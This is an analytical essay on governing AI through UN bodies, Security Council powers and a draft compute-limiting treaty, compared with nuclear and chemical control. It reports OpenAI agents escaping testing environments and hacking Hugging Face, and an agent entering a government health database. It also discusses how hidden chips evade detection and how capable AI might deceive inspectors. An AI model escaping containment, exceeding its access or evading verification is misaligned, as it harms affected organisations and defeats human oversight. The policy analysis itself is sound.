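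The reply justifies an emergency measure better than a permanent one, because the Council could have given its rules an expiry date and asked the Assembly to negotiate a replacement. Security Council Report supports this approach on practical grounds, observing that rules meant for everyone tend to work better when a wider group has negotiated them. Most of the objectors have since accepted the resolution in practice. Pakistan criticised the draft but voted for it as a Council member. In November 2022, nine months into Russia's war in Ukraine, the Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate of the resolution's oversight committee until 2032.

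States have complied much better on paper than in practice. More than 180 of the 193 UN members have sent the committee at least one report, but many have not updated theirs for years. The committee has at most nine experts, or one for every 21 countries. They compare each state's laws with a long checklist and visit only when a government invites them. They cannot inspect a laboratory or declare a violation. The committee also had no chair for much of 2026 because of the dispute over Iran.

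According to the OPCW, 131 members of the chemical treaty had passed all the laws it requires by November 2025, and 62 had passed only some of them or none. Those laws overlap heavily with the laws required by Resolution 1540, so a large minority of states are probably still in breach of the Council's order more than 20 years after it was issued. Many are small or poor countries with no chemical industry and few lawyers to spare. The Council has never punished a state for failing to comply, and sanctions would make little sense against a government that lacks the staff to draft a law.

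### What could be copied

Export controls were the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy, because governments can restrict their own exports without anyone else's consent. Australia brought suppliers together in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with gas made from ingredients bought in the West. The Australia Group now has more than 40 members, which keep common lists of chemicals, microbes and equipment to control. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is not based on a treaty, and many developing countries resent it. At the biological weapons talks, some of them want a right to challenge refused exports, but exporting countries will not give up the final decision. CBW Events notes that this dispute has gone on for decades and that no text has ever satisfied everyone.

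Declarations were also easy to copy, but they are much less useful when nobody checks them. Since 1987, members of the biological treaty have promised to exchange information each year about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Only about half usually do so, and no inspector follows up. Inspectors do follow up under the chemical treaty, which is possible because shells, rockets and specialised plants are large enough to find and count. This stops working when a government uses an ordinary industrial chemical as a weapon, as Syria did with chlorine. Inspectors can investigate the attack, but they have no stockpile to remove beforehand.

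The nuclear system's most distinctive feature is that it accounts for every kilogram of material. This works because nuclear materials cannot multiply and must pass through specialised plants. Chemical weapons production has a few comparable bottlenecks that inspectors can check, mainly in the last steps. Production of microbes has hardly any, so a government that wants to control them has to monitor people, equipment and purchases instead.

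## What the UN has set up for artificial intelligence

When artificial intelligence (AI) became a pressing subject at the UN in 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres first looked to nuclear regulation as a model. In June he told reporters he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which combined deep expertise with limited regulatory powers. He added that only the member states could create it. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had suggested a similar agency a few weeks earlier.

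Three years later the UN has a panel of scientists and a yearly conference on AI. Neither can inspect a data centre, bind a government or a company, or punish anyone. Only the UN Security Council has powers of that kind, and it has not used them on AI.

### Why the advisers did not recommend an agency

In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body of 39 experts from governments, companies and universities. Its interim report, that December, ranked the jobs a world body might do by how strong an institution each would need, from scientific assessment at the weakest to enforcement at the strongest. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel and a policy dialogue twice a year. It did not propose an inspection agency but said governments might need one, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks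 became more serious and more concentrated.

The advisers had heard from people who expected almost unlimited benefits and others who feared human extinction, and did not claim to know who was right. Inspectors also need rules to check compliance with. The IAEA verifies promises that states made in the NPT, but no comparable treaty specifies which AI systems are banned. Governments would have had to negotiate both the rules and the agency while still disagreeing about what the danger was.

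Starting with science might narrow this disagreement. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," Guterres said in a United Nations press release. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argues that governments now base their decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. Most countries also lack the experts to assess the leading AI models, so without a shared panel they have to rely on the companies or those companies' home governments. Climate change is an encouraging precedent, because governments set up a scientific panel in 1988 and signed a treaty four years later.

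The atomic precedent is less encouraging, because in 1946 the UN's scientists found no technical reason why control should be impossible, and governments still could not agree. AI also leaves less time. The UN's new panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", because by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Waiting for science would be easier to defend if governments had agreed in advance which findings would lead them to create an agency.

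### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

In September 2024, days after the advisers reported, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that promised both a panel and a dialogue. Settling the details took another eleven months. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, sets these terms:

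| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part |
| Task | One report a year on existing research, plus shorter briefs | Discussion for up to two days a year |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | The same |
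| How it decides | Broad agreement; members need not endorse every point | No votes; two co-chairs write a summary |
| Output by November 2026 | A preliminary report and a brief on AI agents | One meeting and its summary |

The Secretary-General proposed the panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China each have two. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

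The resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may only describe the evidence, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 could propose a system of control. Both new bodies must keep to non-military uses of AI, so the panel's report leaves out autonomous weapons. The Assembly discusses military AI separately. Governments have not yet opened the negotiations Guterres wants on a treaty about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

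The panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help that it could not have worked without. The resolution requires such gifts to be made public, but a panel that depends on them has little security. Its mandate is not permanent either, and the Assembly may reconsider both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

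The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It found that AI abilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure them. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence of cases in which they have not. The panel counted more than 40 types of tool for governing AI, from laws to companies' voluntary promises, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent.

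Specialists already knew much of this, but the report is valuable because scientists from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, among others, put their names to it. The panel can also work faster than its yearly schedule suggests. In September it published a brief describing how OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

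The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise as well as risk; gaps in computing power and skills decide which countries benefit; AI must respect human rights and protect children; and no government or company can govern it alone. Hardly any government would object to these statements, which do not oblige governments to do anything.

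Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions during the preparations. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A UN agency that offered only inspection would therefore start with little support from the governments that would have to create it. The IAEA's founders faced the same problem and solved it by promising technical help.

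The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which would be the first negotiated result.

### What governments want from the UN

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe AI, which passed by consensus. The Trump administration has reversed that policy. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

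In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios warned that fear could leave AI, like nuclear power, "abandoned and left unrealized". He has a point about fear, but the example is little evidence about the effects of international oversight, because high costs also held nuclear power back and the IAEA was promoting it all along.

The American refusal is partial. The United States sent an adviser to speak in Geneva, and Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official was interested in limited cooperation. In late September the United States also had a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, outside the UN.

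China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. In *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), Ambassador Jia Guide stresses capacity building and the right of countries to choose AI products without taking sides, but does not mention inspection. China is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, none of them Western. Some specialists at a Brookings Institution discussion thought the organization was more for show than a source of clear commitments.

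The European Union already has binding AI rules for its own market. In Geneva it offered to share that experience, asked that the panel be free of outside pressure and warned of a "race to the bottom", but did not call for a world regulator. Developing countries mostly want the means to use and build AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for existing promises to come with "financing & measurable progress". Many of these countries have made much the same complaint about civil nuclear technology since 1968.

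### The Security Council's debates

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain presiding. According to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said at another meeting in September 2025 that the UN's central concern at its founding had been how to manage nuclear weapons. That was the central concern of the General Assembly's first resolution, but not of the Charter. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) found that members have disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI at all.

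France convened one of these meetings on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

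The heads of two leading AI companies asked the Council for help. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what AI can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways to verify commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked, worried more about a few companies and countries keeping powerful AI to themselves.

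Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore such warnings and promised to pursue global standards through the G20. Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, Xinhua's Chinese service reported. The United States and Russia, permanent members that agree on little else, thus both rejected a world authority over AI.

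Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, raised AI again on 24 November. He asked the Council to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight" and to hold AI companies accountable, as governments do with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The Council has not yet made a binding decision on AI.

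The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* partly blames the Security Council's lack of regular technical advice. It finds that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body for AI, and suggests using existing tools instead, including the experts who monitor sanctions. But a Russian veto closed the North Korea sanctions panel in 2024, and in September 2026 Russia and China vetoed extending the mandate of the Iran panel, which had no members at the time.

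### Legal analysis: what the Council could order

Under the Charter, the Council has much wider legal powers over AI than its record suggests, though that does not mean it would use them.

To restrain a company training an AI system that its own engineers doubt they can control, the Council would first have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39. *Aware but Unwired* calls the application of that article to AI "underdeveloped", but the Charter does not require an aggressor or even hostile intent. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. An AI system that might escape control, or help strangers make a virus, could qualify on similar reasoning.

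Under Chapter VII the Council could then take several kinds of action:

- It could order the government of the country concerned to halt the project and admit inspectors. No treaty forbids training such a system, but none forbade Iran to enrich uranium either when the Council ordered it to stop in 2006.
- It could order every other state to refuse the project computer chips, freeze the company's assets and cut its communications. Article 41 mentions "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which would presumably include the internet.
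- It could require all states to license large AI projects, using Resolution 1540 as a precedent, though many governments would object again.
- If it judged such measures inadequate, it could authorise willing governments to use force, for example against a data centre.

The Council would normally direct its orders to governments, which would have to enforce them against the company under their own laws. The Council must act within the purposes of the Charter, but no court has a general power to review its decisions.

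Any permanent member could veto all of these measures, even if its own company was the target. The United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power the panel counted, so the projects most likely to cause alarm are in countries that can block action against them. The United States could also use its veto to protect an American company's data centre abroad, for example in the Persian Gulf.

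The permanent members have found it easier to agree on rules for private groups. The ban on biological weapons in Resolution 1540 makes no exception for work done with AI, so Amodei's proposal would partly repeat existing law. A new resolution could require governments to make developers test their models for this danger before release, but it would need nine votes and no veto from the United States or China.

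## Whether AI can be governed as uranium is

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. For any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, the agency could inspect AI systems, test them against safety standards and limit how companies released them. The technology specialists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a guide. Wasil (2024) writes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that Hassabis also favours a shared laboratory, modelled on the European physics centre CERN, for the last years of research before human-level AI. Such a laboratory would need inspectors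 too, because it would achieve little if companies carried on the same research elsewhere.

The comparison has spread beyond the industry. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The same week, Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons agency OPCW, cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had managed before (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026).

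Neither OpenAI nor Hassabis has published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer one of the most detailed drafts in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

### One draft treaty, step by step

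Engineers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, through repeated arithmetic. The draft treaty limits how much of this arithmetic a training run can use, counted in individual calculations called floating-point operations. It would ban any run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and smaller ones would not. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

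Each member country would have 120 days to find every large group of AI chips on its territory and bring it into a declared building. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies could keep their chips and keep running existing models. Governments would give the treaty's technical agency a register of locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until the agency had certified its destruction. The agency would track new chips from the factory onward, and a factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making them.

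Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the declared data centres, with cameras and meters for power use and network traffic. They could rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show them its code and data and get written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. If the agency could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

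The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods could produce a more dangerous model with the same amount of computation. Officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. In 1946 Lilienthal's consultants had foreseen similar surveillance of atomic scientists and expected Americans to find it obnoxious.

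A country that suspected another of hiding a project could request a challenge inspection, which would require the accused country to open the site within 24 hours. But a council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory, which no state can do under the chemical weapons treaty. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this by watching the other country.

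A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb a project it had credible evidence against, even in a country that had never joined, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty on a year's notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its most advanced chip-making equipment. North Korea had to give only three months' notice to leave the NPT, and it kept its reactor.

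### What counting chips could and could not detect

Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in a tank because they are separate objects. Inspectors can check them against a list, as they do with reactor fuel assemblies, without any measurement error. The difficulty is finding undeclared chips.

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 in realistic use performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden group of 1,000 would therefore reach the banned level in

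*10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.*

At 2025 prices those chips would cost roughly $31 million, which many companies could afford, let alone governments.

Other proposals set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found four that specify a ban, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. They also worked out how visible a hidden data centre of each size would be. Combining the two sets of figures gives the following:

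| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Power needed | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | 100 megawatts | A very large site with its own electrical substation |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 3 years | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
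| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can usually find sites in the first two rows if the owner makes no effort to hide them. The evidence for the cut-off at 10,000 chips is thin, because it comes from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tried to hide its chips might conceal 10,000 or more.

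Sales records help to fill the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips in one place would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the site could hardly stay secret. But the same chips would be very hard to find if they were spread over a thousand ordinary-looking buildings, and the chips in each building could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in less than two weeks.

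Even near-perfect accounting would not enforce that limit. Inspectors who found 99.99 percent of the 20.2 million chips would still miss about 2,000, which could complete a banned run in six days. If the limit were 10²⁷, the same chips would need almost 16 years to reach it and would be obsolete by then. Chip counting can therefore enforce a high limit fairly well but a low one badly. Nobody knows how dangerous a model trained just below the high limit would be.

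Time works against the inspectors in one way and for them in another. Researchers have been finding ways to reach the same level of ability with about a third as much arithmetic each year. If that continued for three years, the thousand hidden chips would shrink to

*1,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 37 chips.*

The amount of plutonium a bomb needs does not fall like this, and this difference is the main reason the draft restricts research. But chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for generations. If inspectors controlled all new production, a secret stock of chips would gradually lose its value.

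### Chips and uranium compared

Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear control as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition, and in their view nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones.

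This understates how few companies can make the chips today. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies produce the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Iran hid an enrichment plant inside a mountain, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, nobody can yet hide a factory for leading AI chips. Smuggling is still serious, though. Scher and colleagues estimate it at between 100,000 and a million H100s, and the upper figure would be about a twentieth of the chips in Epoch AI's count. Suppliers could probably track most new chips for some years, but tracking most of them would not be enough for a treaty with a low training limit.

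Copying is a much bigger difference. A country that wants a second bomb has to enrich more uranium, but a finished AI model is a computer file that can be copied. In this respect AI is closer to a microbe, which anyone with a sample can regrow. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the draft's limit, and had published the weights of many of them for anyone to download. The draft limits further training of these models but doesn't try to stop people from using them. Downloadable models also weaken any cartel, as Horowitz and Kahn point out. If these models are good enough for most businesses, armies and criminals, fewer users need what the cartel is withholding.

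A developer without a model's file can still copy some of its abilities by training a new model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Many developers use distillation on their own models, but in early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using it on OpenAI's. The draft would limit the computation used in distillation because it is a form of training. Distillation is still a problem for anyone counting chips, since a model trained on another's answers may learn more from the same amount of computation than one trained without them.

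Private ownership is less of an obstacle to governing AI than it first appears. Companies run most of the leading AI projects, whereas governments ran the bomb programmes of the 1940s. Treaties bind only governments, but governments can pass laws that apply a treaty's terms to companies, as the United States did for its chemical industry in 1998. Governments can also supervise private operators closely. Most American nuclear power stations are privately owned, and each has two resident government inspectors.

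Commercial interests matter more. A treaty banning bombs doesn't reduce a power company's electricity sales, but the draft AI treaty would stop AI companies from making the increasingly capable general-purpose models they sell. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful technology and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that AI belongs in a different category. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every part of the economy, and they stress that it is not a weapon in itself. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who has written about the IAEA's origins, points out that the line between peaceful and military nuclear use was negotiated. Governments argued for years over which plants to inspect, and they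 still disagree about whether the NPT protects a right to enrich uranium. AI's many peaceful uses therefore do not rule out control. But the nuclear negotiators could agree on what they were trying to prevent, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The draft treaty has to limit the amount of computation, which is at best a rough measure of the danger.

Violations are also harder to detect. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, note that nuclear materials leave tiny traces that inspectors can identify. North Korea's plutonium samples revealed work it had done years earlier. Software leaves no comparable physical trace, so inspectors would depend mostly on records, power meters and cameras.

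Inspectors do have one useful physical clue. With the methods of 2025, training an AI model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one did. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables, which would let a company serve its customers but not train a large new model. This might stop working if engineers learned to train over slower connections. Monitoring devices inside the chips would be more convenient, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Unlike uranium, AI might also help a cheat deceive inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that it may be very difficult to build checks that could withstand a highly capable AI working against them.

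The last difference is what a country gains from having more of the technology. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the value of nuclear weapons is close to all-or-nothing, since even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. AI's value rises gradually with its quality. If so, a country that can already destroy its enemy can accept a cap on warheads fairly easily, while a country that caps its AI may give up an advantage every year.

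Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The draft treaty rests on a similar idea, that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so its task is harder than the nuclear regime's. Most people consider the NPT a success even though India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired bombs outside it or after leaving it. Under the draft's assumption, one such failure could kill everyone. If the critics are right and AI's value rises gradually, an imperfect agreement could still do some good by slowing the most dangerous projects.

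### Would governments agree?

Stewart (2023) argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states act together only once they agree that a danger is credible and know what it consists of. Everyone had seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but nobody had yet shown a credible way AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis made a similar point in the same month and worried that talk of extinction was distracting people from the harm AI was already doing, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries.

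The evidence has changed since 2023. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that loss of control can happen on a small scale, but not that AI could kill everyone, and experts still disagree widely about that. Even agreement about the danger would not be enough. The American and Soviet governments both understood the atomic bomb in 1946 but could not agree on who should give up an advantage first.

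Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept their treaty. At the UN in September 2026, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, but said practical solutions were needed. That same week, the American government told the Security Council that it saw no reason for a new global structure. In October, Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy in Moscow told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread was so hard to control.

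Other countries would also object that the United States and China could amend the draft treaty by themselves and bind every member to the changes, which even the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states cannot do. In one respect the draft is fairer than the NPT, because it holds the two leading powers to the same training limit as everyone else. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but has no seat at the UN, would need a special arrangement, as it already has for nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

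The two powers could start with steps smaller than a full treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that they first promise not to attack each other's hospitals and power grids with AI. They would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems each year and give notice of large training runs. Neither side would give up much, and the steps could end at any time, so neither would have to take most of the early risk, as each side feared it would in 1946.

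### Several institutions instead of one

Critics of the nuclear model want rules for AI, but would base them on those of other industries. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages with independent audits, much as the US Food and Drug Administration handles medicines. They would also create an international body to gather evidence, like the UN's climate panel, or expand the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules on radio. Horowitz and Kahn point to the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications, and think that pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from this more practical work.

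Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge a "regime complex". For AI, it might include the UN's scientific panel, technical standards bodies, national regulators, a group of chip suppliers and a separate agreement between the United States and China. A government that blocked one part could not stop the others, whereas a single permanent member can veto action by the Security Council. But the arrangement would leave gaps, and companies could look for the country with the weakest rules.

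Regulators of products would miss dangers that arise before a product is sold. A drug agency mainly controls what a company may sell, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing. National regulators could cover this by inspecting laboratories, which is consistent with the critics' argument. They would still need a way to know whether a rival country was doing the same, which is the problem nuclear inspectors were meant to solve.

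The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Nuclear control is also a regime complex, comprising the IAEA, the NPT, the suppliers' clubs and the Security Council, and Scher and colleagues expect that several agreements would be needed to do what their single draft does. The camps still disagree over whether one of the institutions should be able to inspect a data centre in a foreign country and shut it down. The critics' answer is probably enough for the AI systems in use today, but it offers little protection if a government decides to build something that other governments would regard as an intolerable threat.

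### Who would enforce it?

Wasil supports international agreements on AI but warns that an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would also depend on the great powers. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran only because its permanent members agreed at the time, and Russia's veto protected Syria.

The draft treaty is meant to avoid this by letting any member act alone, and it classes such action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That is legally doubtful, because a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense of the term. A treaty cannot override the Charter, and a country that never joined would not have agreed to be bombed. The treaty's promise not to retaliate would also bind only its members.

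The threat might be believable against a small country even without this legal support, but carrying it out against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Each could also veto any penalty the council proposed against it, so the main reason for either to stay in the treaty would be that leaving would lead the other to resume its own AI programme.

They might have very little time to respond. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, its engineers could pass the 10²⁴ limit in three hours. That would not be a catastrophe in itself, since companies have trained many larger models, but a run a thousand times larger would take only four months. By contrast, under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions that they left out of the draft,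 such as installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or moving the most important data centres to third countries.

Wasil would accept a temporary agreement that gave researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI. That might take 10, 30 or 50 years, whereas the United States left the Iran nuclear deal after less than three.
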